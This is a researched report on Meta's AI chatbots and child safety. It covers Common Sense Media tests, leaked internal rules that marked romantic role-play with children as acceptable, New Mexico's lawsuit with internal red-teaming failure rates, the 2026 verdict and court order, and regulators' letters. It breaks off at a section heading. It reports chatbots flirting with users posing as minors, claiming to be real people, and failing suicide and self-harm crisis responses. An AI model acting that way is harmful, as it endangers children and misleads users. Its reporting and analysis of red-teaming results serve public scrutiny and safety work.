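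Common Sense Media concluded that the shared faults reflect basic limits of language models and not only each company's choices. That may be right for long conversations, but the scenario about leaving school suggests that Meta could have done better with the technology of the time. Claude gave the better reply there, even though it had no special protections for teenagers. However, the group published no scores, and its ranking rests on the testers' judgement and a selection of transcripts.

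The testers also noticed that ChatGPT adapted its advice to a teenager's age, while the other three chatbots said they did not know the user's age, even when the user had given it at registration. A chatbot's statements about what it knows are poor evidence of how its software uses account data. But if the model replying to a 14-year-old did not have the user's age, it would have to guess when to involve a parent.

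The November tests did not cover Meta's AI characters. The closest comparison is Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), an April assessment that also judged Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion products unacceptable for minors. Torney's evidence included a Character.AI chatbot that claimed to be real too, so this problem was not unique to Meta. Unlike the other companies, Meta placed its characters in the same inbox as a teenager's actual friends.

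### Meta's replies and the group's campaign

Torney said that Common Sense Media sent Meta its August findings two business days before publication, which he described as the group's standard practice. He said that only Meta's crisis communications team replied, whereas other AI companies usually respond through the staff responsible for product safety.

Meta maintained that it had built protections for teenagers into its AI products from the start, including safe responses on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, as Northeast Herald's *Meta to block AI chatbots from talking about suicide with teenagers* reported. On 29 August it announced that it would train its chatbots to avoid these subjects with teenagers. Its spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called the added guardrails "an extra precaution", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Meta pledge fixes, parental control after teen suicide*.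 She also acknowledged that the chatbots had previously discussed these subjects with teenagers in ways that Meta considered appropriate. The disagreement was therefore partly about policy, since Meta had thought its assistant could discuss self-harm safely with a 14-year-old and the testers thought it could not.

The testers tried again on 12 September and still obtained harmful replies, including one that missed signs of an eating disorder. Torney presented this as proof that the guardrails did not work, but he didn't say how many attempts the testers had made. The replies show only that the guardrails still failed in some cases two weeks after the announcement.

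Meta responded to the November comparison by saying the tests came before "important updates to make AI safer for teens". At least some of the ChatGPT tests used rules that OpenAI issued on 27 October, so testing continued until at least that date. But Common Sense Media gave no dates for its Meta AI tests, so outsiders cannot check Meta's objection.

On the day it released the August assessment, Common Sense Media (2025) also launched a petition against Meta's AI companions at StopMetaAI.org, asking Meta to bar under-18s from all its AI products. It had already taken the position in April that minors should not use AI companions. The group therefore had a reason to choose the worst transcripts and describe them in the strongest terms.

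The wording of two Common Sense Media documents suggests that campaigning affected how the group presented its findings. In its assessment, the group wrote that the problem of sexual role-play had "not been entirely fixed" and acknowledged that filtering had improved. In its testimony, it said the problem "has not been fixed" and did not mention the improvement.

There is less evidence that the campaign decided the ratings. A week after the Meta assessment, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) announced a "High Risk" rating for Gemini's versions for children and teenagers, one step better than Meta AI's "Unacceptable". The group also rates ChatGPT 5 "High" and xAI's Grok "Unacceptable". Not all of its financial interests set it against technology companies, since the institute that now runs its assessments takes money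 from some of the companies whose products it tests.

Other testers could settle more of these doubts by repeating the work and publishing their totals. But Torney (2025) told senators in October, in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, that the platforms' terms of service leave independent researchers in significant legal uncertainty.

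## Meta's internal rules for chatbot replies

Testers outside Meta could see its chatbots' replies but had to guess at the rules behind them. On 14 August 2025, two weeks before Common Sense Media published its assessment, Reuters revealed some of those rules. Horwitz had obtained a copy of the Content Risk Standards, Meta's instructions to the people training its chatbots, and described them in a story that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards had marked romantic conversation with a child as acceptable.

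This meant that when a chatbot in the earlier tests flirted with a tester who claimed to be 14, it may have been following Meta's rules rather than breaking them.

### What the document was for

The Content Risk Standards ran to more than 200 pages and covered both Meta AI and the AI characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved it. Employees and contractors used it when building and training the chatbots.

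In Hendrix's *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (2025), a podcast interview, Horwitz explained that trainers could look up similar cases in Meta's rules when they wanted to know whether a reply to a particular prompt was good enough. "Acceptable" meant only that nobody needed to adjust the model because of the reply, even if it might be unfortunate.

The document likewise cautioned that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This counts in Meta's favour, because marking a reply as acceptable is different from asking for it, and nothing in the published excerpts instructed a chatbot to pursue romance with children. But if raters accept a romantic reply to a child, engineers have no reason to train the model to stop giving such replies.

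Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, said documents like this are some of the best descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta had kept this one confidential but wanted AI companies to be more open about their decisions on how their systems behave.

### Where Meta drew the lines

The rules relied largely on examples. Each gave a sample prompt, a reply Meta considered acceptable and often one it considered unacceptable, with a note explaining the difference. Trainers were meant to infer from these examples which replies were allowed.

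Under Meta's rules, a chatbot could engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations and describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive. It could not describe a child under 13 in terms that indicated sexual desirability. Jackson reported that it also could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, a limit that had no age threshold.

Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reproduced two sample replies to a user who addressed the chatbot as a lover and mentioned still being in high school. In the reply Meta deemed acceptable, the chatbot led the user to bed and described an embrace, implying sex without naming it. In the unacceptable one, it told the user that they were about to have sex. Reuters presented the example as role-play with a minor, although some American high-school students are 18.

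Another sample prompt came from a user who claimed to be eight and drew attention to their own body. Meta's writers accepted a reply that admired the child's body at length in romantic language, explaining in a note that a chatbot could describe a child as attractive. The limit for under-13s therefore applied only once praise of a child's looks became sexual, and a contractor reviewing sample replies had to judge when that happened.

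An eight-year-old is well below Meta's minimum age, so whoever wrote the example must have expected that younger children would use the chatbots anyway, or that some users would pretend to be children. Either way, the writers could have required the chatbot to refuse, but they chose to allow a compliment.

The graphic scenario that Meta AI acted out in John Cena's voice with a supposed 14-year-old broke the rule against describing sexual actions, so the model or the filters failed to apply an existing rule. But the rules may have allowed many of the romantic scenes that The Wall Street Journal still obtained after Meta's spring changes. Meta did not remove the permission for romantic role-play with children until August, so if its staff had written that permission by the spring, a trainer checking those scenes could have approved many of them. Reuters did not report when Meta's staff wrote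 the passages.

Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Characters told Common Sense Media's testers that they attended the same school, and Meta had not told its trainers to prevent such claims.

### The age line and older teenagers

Critics noticed that the rule on sexual desirability protected only children under 13. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta's AI Chatbot* concluded that Meta must have thought it acceptable to describe 13- to 17-year-olds in terms of their sexual desirability. The group campaigns against sexual exploitation and was asking Congress to expose technology companies to more lawsuits, but its inference should still be judged on its merits.

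There are good reasons to think the ban covering children "under 13" did not extend to older minors. Meta's lawyers had approved the document, and lawyers know that a ban protecting one group raises the question of how everyone else may be treated. A rule meant to protect all minors could just as easily have said "under 18". The pair of replies about the high-school student also supports this reading, since the one labeled acceptable treated a teenager as an object of physical desire.

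But a rule that forbids something for younger children permits it for older ones only if no other rule covers them. At least one other rule, the ban on describing sexual actions, applied to children of any age, and Meta's writers used it to reject a reply to a high-school student. That ban would not have covered a sexual description of a teenager's body that mentioned no act, so the published rules leave a gap. Another passage may have filled it, but Reuters quoted only a few sentences from a document of more than 200 pages, and those do not show what the rest said about 13- to 17-year-olds.

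Meta's rules explicitly allowed romantic and sensual role-play with teenagers, including scenes that led up to sex. The excerpts don't establish that Meta also approved of sexual descriptions of teenagers. That is an inference from the age cutoff, and criticism of the rules doesn't depend on it.

### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said that after questions from Reuters earlier in August, it had removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Stone called the examples and notes "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on sexualised chats with minors inconsistently.

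In its statement to Engadget, Meta distinguished its policies from the "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" that accompanied them, which it described as the work of teams grappling with hypothetical cases. This implied that the policies had always been sound and that the mistakes were in the accompanying material. Stone also said that the erroneous notes had been added to the underlying document, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*.

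Meta's admission that its enforcement was inconsistent fits awkwardly with the rest of its explanation. Inconsistent enforcement means catching some violations and missing others, but a contractor who correctly followed the notes would have approved a romantic reply to a child every time. If a sound policy existed elsewhere, the people training the chatbots had instructions that contradicted it.

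### Whether "error" is the right word

Meta's explanation is more plausible than it may first appear. Several departments can approve a 200-page document without anyone reading every example in it. If someone added the notes after they signed off, the departments had not approved them. A team writing hundreds of hypothetical cases, many of them deliberately unpleasant, could also overlook how one would look to a parent. The passages conflicted with Meta's public statements, and a company would not normally choose to put such a conflict in writing.

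The passages are too consistent to be accidental. The general permission, the rule about attractiveness, the under-13 line and the paired replies all follow the same approach, which was to allow romance but not explicit sex. Horwitz told Hendrix that the rules were "an operational document" and that Meta had used them to train the model. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that ParentsTogether Action, which had tested Meta AI in April, concluded that the rules were "not an oversight".

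The timing also counts against Meta, which had changed the assistant for teen accounts that spring after The Wall Street Journal presented its findings. Anyone checking the rules on minors then should have found these passages, if they were already there. They were still in the document when Reuters began asking about it in August.

Internal messages later disclosed in a court case make a simple oversight even less likely. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a copy of a Reuters report, describes a March 2024 exchange in which employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. The messages don't show who wrote the notes in the Content Risk Standards, but they show that Meta was developing the idea of chatbot romance for teenagers well before 2025.

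"Error" can mean that nobody intended the rule, or that people intended it and the company now regrets it. The evidence fits the second meaning better, but it does not show how senior those people were. Meta's claim that senior policy staff never meant to authorise such conversations could be true even if the people who wrote the notes did mean to.

The document's edit history could settle much of this by showing who added the passages and when, and who then approved the document. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and version for a Senate inquiry. Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, asked how the examples had been added and approved.

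### The rules that Meta left in place

Meta did not revise the other passages that Reuters had asked about. The rules allowed statements that demeaned people for their race but not statements that dehumanised them, so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with quartz crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It could not, however, give definitive medical advice with words such as "I recommend". It could invent a story about a living member of the British royal family having a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the story was untrue. The rules were stricter on sexualised pictures of celebrities. Meta AI had to refuse requests for naked pictures of Taylor Swift, and for one topless request the suggested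 alternative was a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

These passages are relevant to the dispute over "error" because they took the same form as the ones Meta withdrew. Meta disowned the examples about children, calling them notes separate from its policies, but it kept other examples from the same document and its permission for romantic role-play with adults. So at least some of the examples reflected what the company wanted its trainers to do.

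### Producing speech rather than hosting it

Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of the material in the document, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She distinguished between a platform that allows a user to post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. Douek said the law has not yet settled how to treat the second case, but that morally, ethically and technically it is "clearly a different question".

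The usual reasons for letting a platform leave up offensive posts don't easily apply to replies from Meta AI. Facebook users have an interest in expressing their views, and a company that checked every post in advance would have to block a great deal of harmless speech. Meta AI has no view to express, and Meta can shape its replies before anyone sees them. The difference may also matter in US courts, which have read Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as protecting platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to text that a platform's own software writes.

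Meta held its own chatbots to a stricter standard than its users in depicting celebrities, but to a looser one in talking to children. Horwitz told Hendrix he was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of Swift that Meta AI was forbidden to make. Meta's published rules for users, *Child sexual exploitation, abuse, and nudity*, prohibit content and interactions that sexually exploit children, and Horwitz was confident that Meta would not allow a human user to talk to a child in the ways the Content Risk Standards allowed a chatbot to.

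Some arguments support treating a chatbot's replies more like a user's speech. Hendrix pointed out that some civil-society groups, in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, regard replies as partly the expression of the people who create and use a chatbot, and say that users have a right to receive information. This argument has some force for user-made characters, whose personalities members of the public write, and for adults who ask for a particular kind of story, but it is much weaker when Meta's own assistant replies to an eight-year-old.

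### What the rules can prove, and the version that followed

Meta's written rules are better evidence of what its trainers could let through than a screenshot of one alarming reply, which may be a fluke. The rules also partly rebut Meta's complaint that reporters had manufactured their results, because Meta's own staff had imagined a high-school student in a romantic role-play and decided how far the chatbot could go.

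Meta's internal rules can't show what its chatbots told real minors. The sample prompts were hypothetical, and the published excerpts contain no record of conversations or count of how often a model gave replies like those marked acceptable. Whether a company permits or forbids a reply doesn't establish how often its model gives it. The test conversations are only partial evidence of what the chatbots told minors, because the testers were adults.

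Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document. The Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, demanded that the company release it, according to the TechCrunch article. Part of a later set of rules also leaked. At the end of September 2025, Business Insider obtained the guidelines that contractors were then using to train the chatbots and published an excerpt, according to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025).

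Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Meta reversed its earlier rules and barred romantic role-play if the user was a minor or if a user of any age asked the chatbot to play one. The new guidelines also barred giving minors advice about intimate physical contact. Chatbots could still discuss abuse as a topic, which matters for a child who needs to describe it. Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* adds that chatbots could explain in general terms how grooming works.

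| Type of reply | Rules that Reuters reported in August 2025 | Guidelines reported in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play with a minor | Acceptable | Barred |
| Describing sexual acts to a minor in role-play | Unacceptable | Barred |
| Sexual descriptions of a child | Unacceptable under 13; no rule for ages 13 to 17 in the published excerpts | Barred under 13; sexual role-play barred for all minors |
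| Romantic role-play in which the chatbot plays a minor | No rule in the published excerpts | Barred |

Fox News' summary still includes a separate ban on sexualising children under 13, alongside wider bans covering everyone under 18. If the summary is accurate, a specific rule for children under 13 can coexist with protection for older teenagers, which is another reason to be cautious about what critics inferred from the earlier rule.

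Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy prohibiting sexualised or romantic role-play involving minors and that the company had other guardrails. Like Meta's other age limits, the new ban does not protect a 14-year-old who has registered as an adult and never mentions being younger.

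## Internal messages and test results disclosed in court

In early 2026, a lawsuit by New Mexico brought out evidence about who at Meta wanted chatbots to be able to flirt with teenagers, and how often the chatbots broke existing limits. The Content Risk Standards do not show either. New Mexico had filed the suit more than two years earlier over other harms.

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta on 5 December 2023 after an undercover investigation of Facebook and Instagram. Poritz (2026) reports in *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* that investigators set up decoy accounts of children aged 14 and younger, which received sexually explicit images and posts without showing any interest in them. The suit accused Meta of exposing young users to child sexual abuse material and allowing adults to solicit explicit images from them, according to Fortune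 (2024).

New Mexico claimed that Meta had deceived the public about safety, violating the state's Unfair Practices Act, and that its platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. None of the main allegations listed in the New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing on the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), concerns chatbots. Meta did not open AI Studio until almost eight months after the state sued.

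### How chatbot records entered the case

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The state sought Meta's chatbot records in 2025. In a filing on 10 October, Meta objected that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case. It also said that producing the records would be "entirely infeasible" with two months of fact discovery left and four months until trial. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November.

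Meta had a reasonable argument about the scope of the case, since the state had sued over strangers, feeds and abuse material. But the state also claimed that Meta had misled people about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children, and by 2025 the chatbots were part of both platforms.

Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to exclude all references to chatbots. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had once defended Meta in a copyright case, called this and some of Meta's other requests "quite aggressive" in Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), but added that Meta might have had a specific reason outsiders couldn't see. An expert still presented chatbot test results at the trial, so the request failed at least in part.

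The staff messages date from 2024 and the test results from June 2025, but neither became public until after Meta announced, on 23 January 2026, that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters. The filing containing the messages became public three days later, and the test results followed in February. Public outcry over these documents therefore can't explain the announcement, although Meta already knew which messages the state had obtained.

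### What Meta's staff wrote in 2024

The earliest messages quoted in Reuters' report on the filing are from January 2024, when Meta was building chatbots for companionship. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to creating romantic characters under 18 for adults to talk to, and wrote that he did not believe this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". They were discussing adult users and fictional children, not teenage users. Fifteen months later, The Wall Street Journal reported finding the kind of characters they had objected to.

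In February, an employee whose name is redacted in the court papers messaged colleagues that Zuckerberg believed companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance.

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship", be "less restrictive than proposed", and let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

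In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". In the same exchange, the employees mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

The filing also included an email from Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025. Clegg thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of them. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, and he predicted a backlash from society. Clegg was guessing about how teenagers would behave, but his email shows that objections extended beyond the safety staff to the top of the company.

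### How close the messages come to Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages. Sinha, Davis and Clegg gave their own opinions, so their messages are first-hand evidence of senior staff's objections, but they are not evidence of what Zuckerberg decided.

The February documents are second-hand accounts of Zuckerberg's views. The meeting summary is probably the more reliable of the two if somebody wrote it as a record for attendees, but even careful note-takers condense and rephrase. The March message is weaker evidence still, because an employee was repeating what the generative AI leaders said Zuckerberg had decided, and managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. However, the message is consistent with what followed, as Meta did not announce a way for parents to switch off chats with AI characters until October 2025, 19 months later.

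Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the state was "cherry-picking documents". He argued that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

That is a fair reading of the first February message, which contains both instructions. But that message is also a second-hand account, and since Stone cited it in Meta's defence, the company can't easily dismiss the others for being second-hand.

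The two sides' readings are also more compatible than they sound. Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit chats with younger teenagers while wanting looser rules than his safety staff proposed and no off switch for parents. A ban on "explicit" conversations would still allow romantic scenes that stop short of describing sex, and the Content Risk Standards later set a similar limit for minors. The phrase "at least younger teens" also does not make clear what he wanted for 16- and 17-year-olds.

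The racier conversations mentioned in the meeting summary were for adults, so the summary doesn't show that Zuckerberg wanted fewer limits for children. The main evidence for the claim that he personally blocked a safeguard for minors is the March exchange about parental controls.

There was apparently no disagreement about characters that posed as minors. Sinha and Davis opposed romance between these characters and adults, and so did Zuckerberg, if the February message is accurate. Members of the public still published such characters. If Zuckerberg gave the instruction that Stone described, Meta failed to carry it out.

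The messages strengthen what unnamed employees had told The Wall Street Journal about pressure from Zuckerberg, because they date from the time of the decisions and some have named authors. But the state, which was suing Meta, selected them, and replies it left out could change how some of them read.

In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative also said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. But knowing that a child uses a chatbot is not a substitute for being able to turn it off, which the staff in the March exchange had asked for.

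### The red-teaming results of June 2025

Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, testified for the state as an expert on the systems social media companies use to enforce their rules. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, he cited results from Meta's internal red-teaming tests, dated 6 June 2025, which gave a failure rate for each of three categories.

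| Category | Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% | 96% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% | 95% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from Meta's rates and was not presented by McCoy. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, although a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse a similar one. It still shows why a safeguard that works about a third of the time offers little protection against a user who keeps trying.

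To get such a rate, testers send a chatbot messages that are likely to draw out forbidden replies, and someone counts how many replies break the company's rules. A rate of 66.8% means that about two-thirds of these attempts drew a forbidden reply, not that two-thirds of ordinary conversations did, because most users are not trying to get one.

Meta's earlier figure of 0.02% is the share of responses to under-18s that contained sexual content, while the red-teaming rate indicates how likely a chatbot was to fail when it received messages like the testers'. If both figures described the same chatbot and the same kind of reply, and only messages like the testers' ever produced it, then about one in 3,300 messages from teenagers would have to resemble the testers' for both figures to be right. That is quite plausible, so the two figures are compatible.

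Sampling error is not a serious objection to the highest failure rate, 66.8%. A share that rounds to 66.8% requires at least 184 attempts, and with 184 the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. Even at the bottom of that range, the chatbot would have failed more often than it succeeded.

The choice of test messages matters more. Testers who use only their trickiest messages will get a higher rate than testers who copy what teenagers type. The rate also counts slight and serious breaches equally. And "child sexual exploitation" could cover both an adult asking for a sexual story about a child and a child being drawn into role-play, so the figure doesn't directly measure what a 14-year-old would have received.

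The failure rate could also be an underestimate. In June 2025, Meta's rules still marked romantic role-play with children as acceptable. If the testers scored replies against those rules, a chatbot that flirted with a 13-year-old without describing sex would have passed. The same replies would have produced a higher failure rate under the stricter guidelines that Meta was using by September.

### Whether Meta had released the product

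Meta replied that it never launched the product that was tested. It said the red teaming had raised concerns and that testing is meant to find such problems before a launch. McCoy had described the product as deployed, meaning the public was already using it.

Meta and McCoy disagree about whether the tested chatbot was open to the public. If Meta is right, no teenager used that version, and the results count in the company's favour because it looked for faults, found them and held the product back. McCoy's account would mean that Meta knew by June 2025 that a publicly available chatbot failed more than half of its tests on suicide and self-harm.

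They may have meant different things by "product". Meta AI and user-made characters were both open to the public by June 2025, so Meta had certainly deployed its chatbots. But companies keep testing new versions of products they have already released, and Meta could have abandoned one version while an older one stayed in use. The judge left the question open. Records showing which version the testers used, and which versions Meta then provided to teen accounts, would settle it.

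The dispute matters less in light of tests of the chatbots that teenagers could use. Common Sense Media found that these gave appropriate crisis responses one time in five. That figure is not comparable with Meta's 54.8%, but it suggests that even if Meta never released the version it tested in June, the versions teenagers had were failing on the same subject.

### The verdict of March 2026

The court split the trial in two. A jury heard the deception claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May. In *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan describes the first outcome as a penalty for past misconduct and the second as closer to paying for an environmental clean-up.

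Meta told the jury that it had deceived nobody because it had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. The jurors disagreed after one day of deliberations, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. They found 75,000 violations of the Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

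The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the jury instruction, which required jurors to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. This number is unrelated to chatbot conversations.

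McCoy's testimony on the red-teaming results was a small part of a seven-week trial that was mostly about predators, abuse material and addictive design. It may have hurt Meta's credibility with the jurors, but they did not make separate findings on each risk, so nobody can tell how much the testimony affected the verdict. The verdict establishes that Meta misled young people about the dangers of its platforms, but not that the chatbots were one of those dangers.

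### The August 2026 order

Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for mental health treatment, which brought the total to $942 million. He also ordered changes to the two platforms, including restrictions on chatbots.

The chatbots had a minor role in Biedscheid's reasoning, and only one of his 79 paragraphs of factual findings concerns them. That paragraph relies on testimony in May from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions and the dangers for users under 18. Biedscheid did not cite the 2024 messages or the failure rates. He cited McCoy on addictive design, not on chatbots.

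Later in the judgment, Biedscheid criticised Meta because it "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers were not using chatbots as instructed, after spending much of the trial explaining how they get around its age checks and other safety tools. Meta had made a similar complaint in 2025, when it called The Wall Street Journal's tests manufactured and hypothetical. Biedscheid found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would use chatbots mischievously or maliciously, in ways that cause harm. Under his approach, a company has to plan for such use.

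The order itself has two parts:

- **Users under 18:** Meta must "prohibit and prevent" those in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its AI chatbots.
- **Adult users:** Meta must likewise stop adults in New Mexico from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualised or romantic interaction with anyone under 18.

The first part covers romance as well as sex, so it closes the gap the Content Risk Standards left. It also applies to every minor, with no lower standard for 16- and 17-year-olds. The second part deals with the characters that Sinha and Davis objected to in January 2024.

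The order uses the word "prevent", so a written rule will not satisfy it if the model keeps breaking the rule. Under a literal reading, a single romantic reply to a 17-year-old in Albuquerque would breach the order. Biedscheid set no acceptable failure rate and required no particular test, so the parties may end up arguing about how much failure violates the order.

The word "discusses" could also be too broad. An adult who was abused as a child might talk to a chatbot about it, and a worried parent might ask about messages a daughter received from an older man. Both would be discussing a sexualised interaction with a minor. Biedscheid presumably did not mean to stop such conversations, but he wrote no exception for them. Meta's September 2025 guidelines did let chatbots discuss abuse as a topic.

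The order does not mention what chatbots tell teenagers about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, the subjects of Common Sense Media's most serious findings. Its chatbot section also does not require the parental off switch that staff had asked for in 2024. Biedscheid stated that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, because WhatsApp does not recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That distinction makes sense for recommendations but less so for chatbots, since a conversation with Meta AI carries the same risks on WhatsApp as on the other two apps.

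The protection for minors again depends on Meta knowing which users are minors. The order goes somewhat further than Meta's existing practice, because when Meta believes a user is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat them as under 18 until they prove otherwise. Meta must also check profiles, images, posts and comments in New Mexico for signs that users have admitted to a different age. That list doesn't include messages to a chatbot, where a child may well mention being in eighth grade.

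Biedscheid refused to order changes to recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay because he reasoned that such orders would affect how Meta displays other people's posts, and so could conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230. He raised neither problem when he restricted the chatbots. He may have treated them differently because their replies come from Meta's own software, but he did not explain the difference. His ruling therefore does not settle whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's replies.

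### Enforcement and the appeal

The restrictions last five years and apply only in New Mexico, which had about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024. Meta must report on its progress to the court and the state twice a year. Biedscheid turned down the state's request for an independent monitor, so the state will have to find breaches itself and then ask the court for further measures or penalties.

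*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the safeguards. It also cites a law professor's view that Meta could identify users in New Mexico reasonably well from their internet addresses.

When the order was issued, Meta's guidelines already barred romantic role-play with minors, and the company had announced the suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters. The order's main practical effect on romantic role-play is to stop Meta from quietly lifting that ban in New Mexico. The order also covers the Meta AI assistant, which the suspension did not.

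An appeal may delay even that effect. Meta rejected the ruling and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The order pauses the five-year period during an appeal if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment. Searchlight New Mexico, a local news organisation, reported that Meta had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond but had not filed an appeal by 26 August. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026), and said he would ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime.

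### The multistate settlement

On 26 August, Meta announced a settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which New Mexico did not take part. The 51 had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Their litigation, like New Mexico's, began in 2023.

Gioino (2026) lists the settlement's main terms in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., strengthen age verification and accept an independent auditor for five years. The deal still needed court approval. Wilkins (2026) gives a similar list in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, and neither list includes any restriction on chatbots.

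Torrez told Gioino that he had hoped a national settlement would match what his state had won, including its "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". He had an interest in presenting his own result as the stronger one. His department gave the ban less prominence in its briefing on the case, which lists ten reforms that the judge ordered but does not include the chatbot restrictions.

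The settlement could still affect chatbots indirectly, because better age verification would move more teenagers who registered as adults into teen accounts, which have the more restricted version of Meta AI. But that version's limits on romance would remain Meta's own policy in the participating states, and the terms reported in August would not stop the company from loosening them.

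## How lawmakers, attorneys general and regulators responded

New Mexico's lawsuit forced Meta to hand over records and ended in court-enforceable orders. Most of the other official responses had far less legal force. Between late May and mid-September 2025, attorneys general, senators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Meta eight main letters, demands and orders about its chatbots. Four went only to Meta, and the rest also went to companies such as Character.AI, whose chatbots some families blamed for their children's deaths.

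### Letters, demands and orders

A company can legally ignore an official's letter of questions, but it faces pressure to answer because of what the official might do next. A state attorney general can sue, and a senator can hold a hearing or write a bill.

Demands for documents vary in legal force. When the chair of a Senate subcommittee writes to a company asking for records, the company can refuse unless the subcommittee follows up with a subpoena, an order that Congress can enforce through contempt proceedings. State attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas from the start, although the recipient can ask a judge to narrow them or set them aside.

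The FTC's orders were binding too. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency make companies answer detailed written questions, and a company that doesn't answer can face daily penalties. But officials need a court order, a settlement or a new law to make a company change its product.

| Date in 2025 | Action | Sent to | Reply due | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Letter from 28 state attorneys general | Meta | 10 June | No |
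| 15 August | Senator Hawley's demand for documents | Meta | 19 September | Not without a subpoena |
| 18 August | Texas civil investigative demands | Meta and Character.AI | Not announced | Yes |
| 19 August | Letter from ten senators | Meta | 1 September | No |
| 25 August | Letter from 44 attorneys general | Meta and other AI companies | None set | No |
| 8 September | Senator Markey's letter | Meta | 29 September | No |
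| 11 September | FTC orders | Meta, Instagram and five others | Not announced | Yes |
| 18 September | Senator Hawley's second demand | Meta and four others | 17 October | Not without a subpoena |

### The first letter, in May

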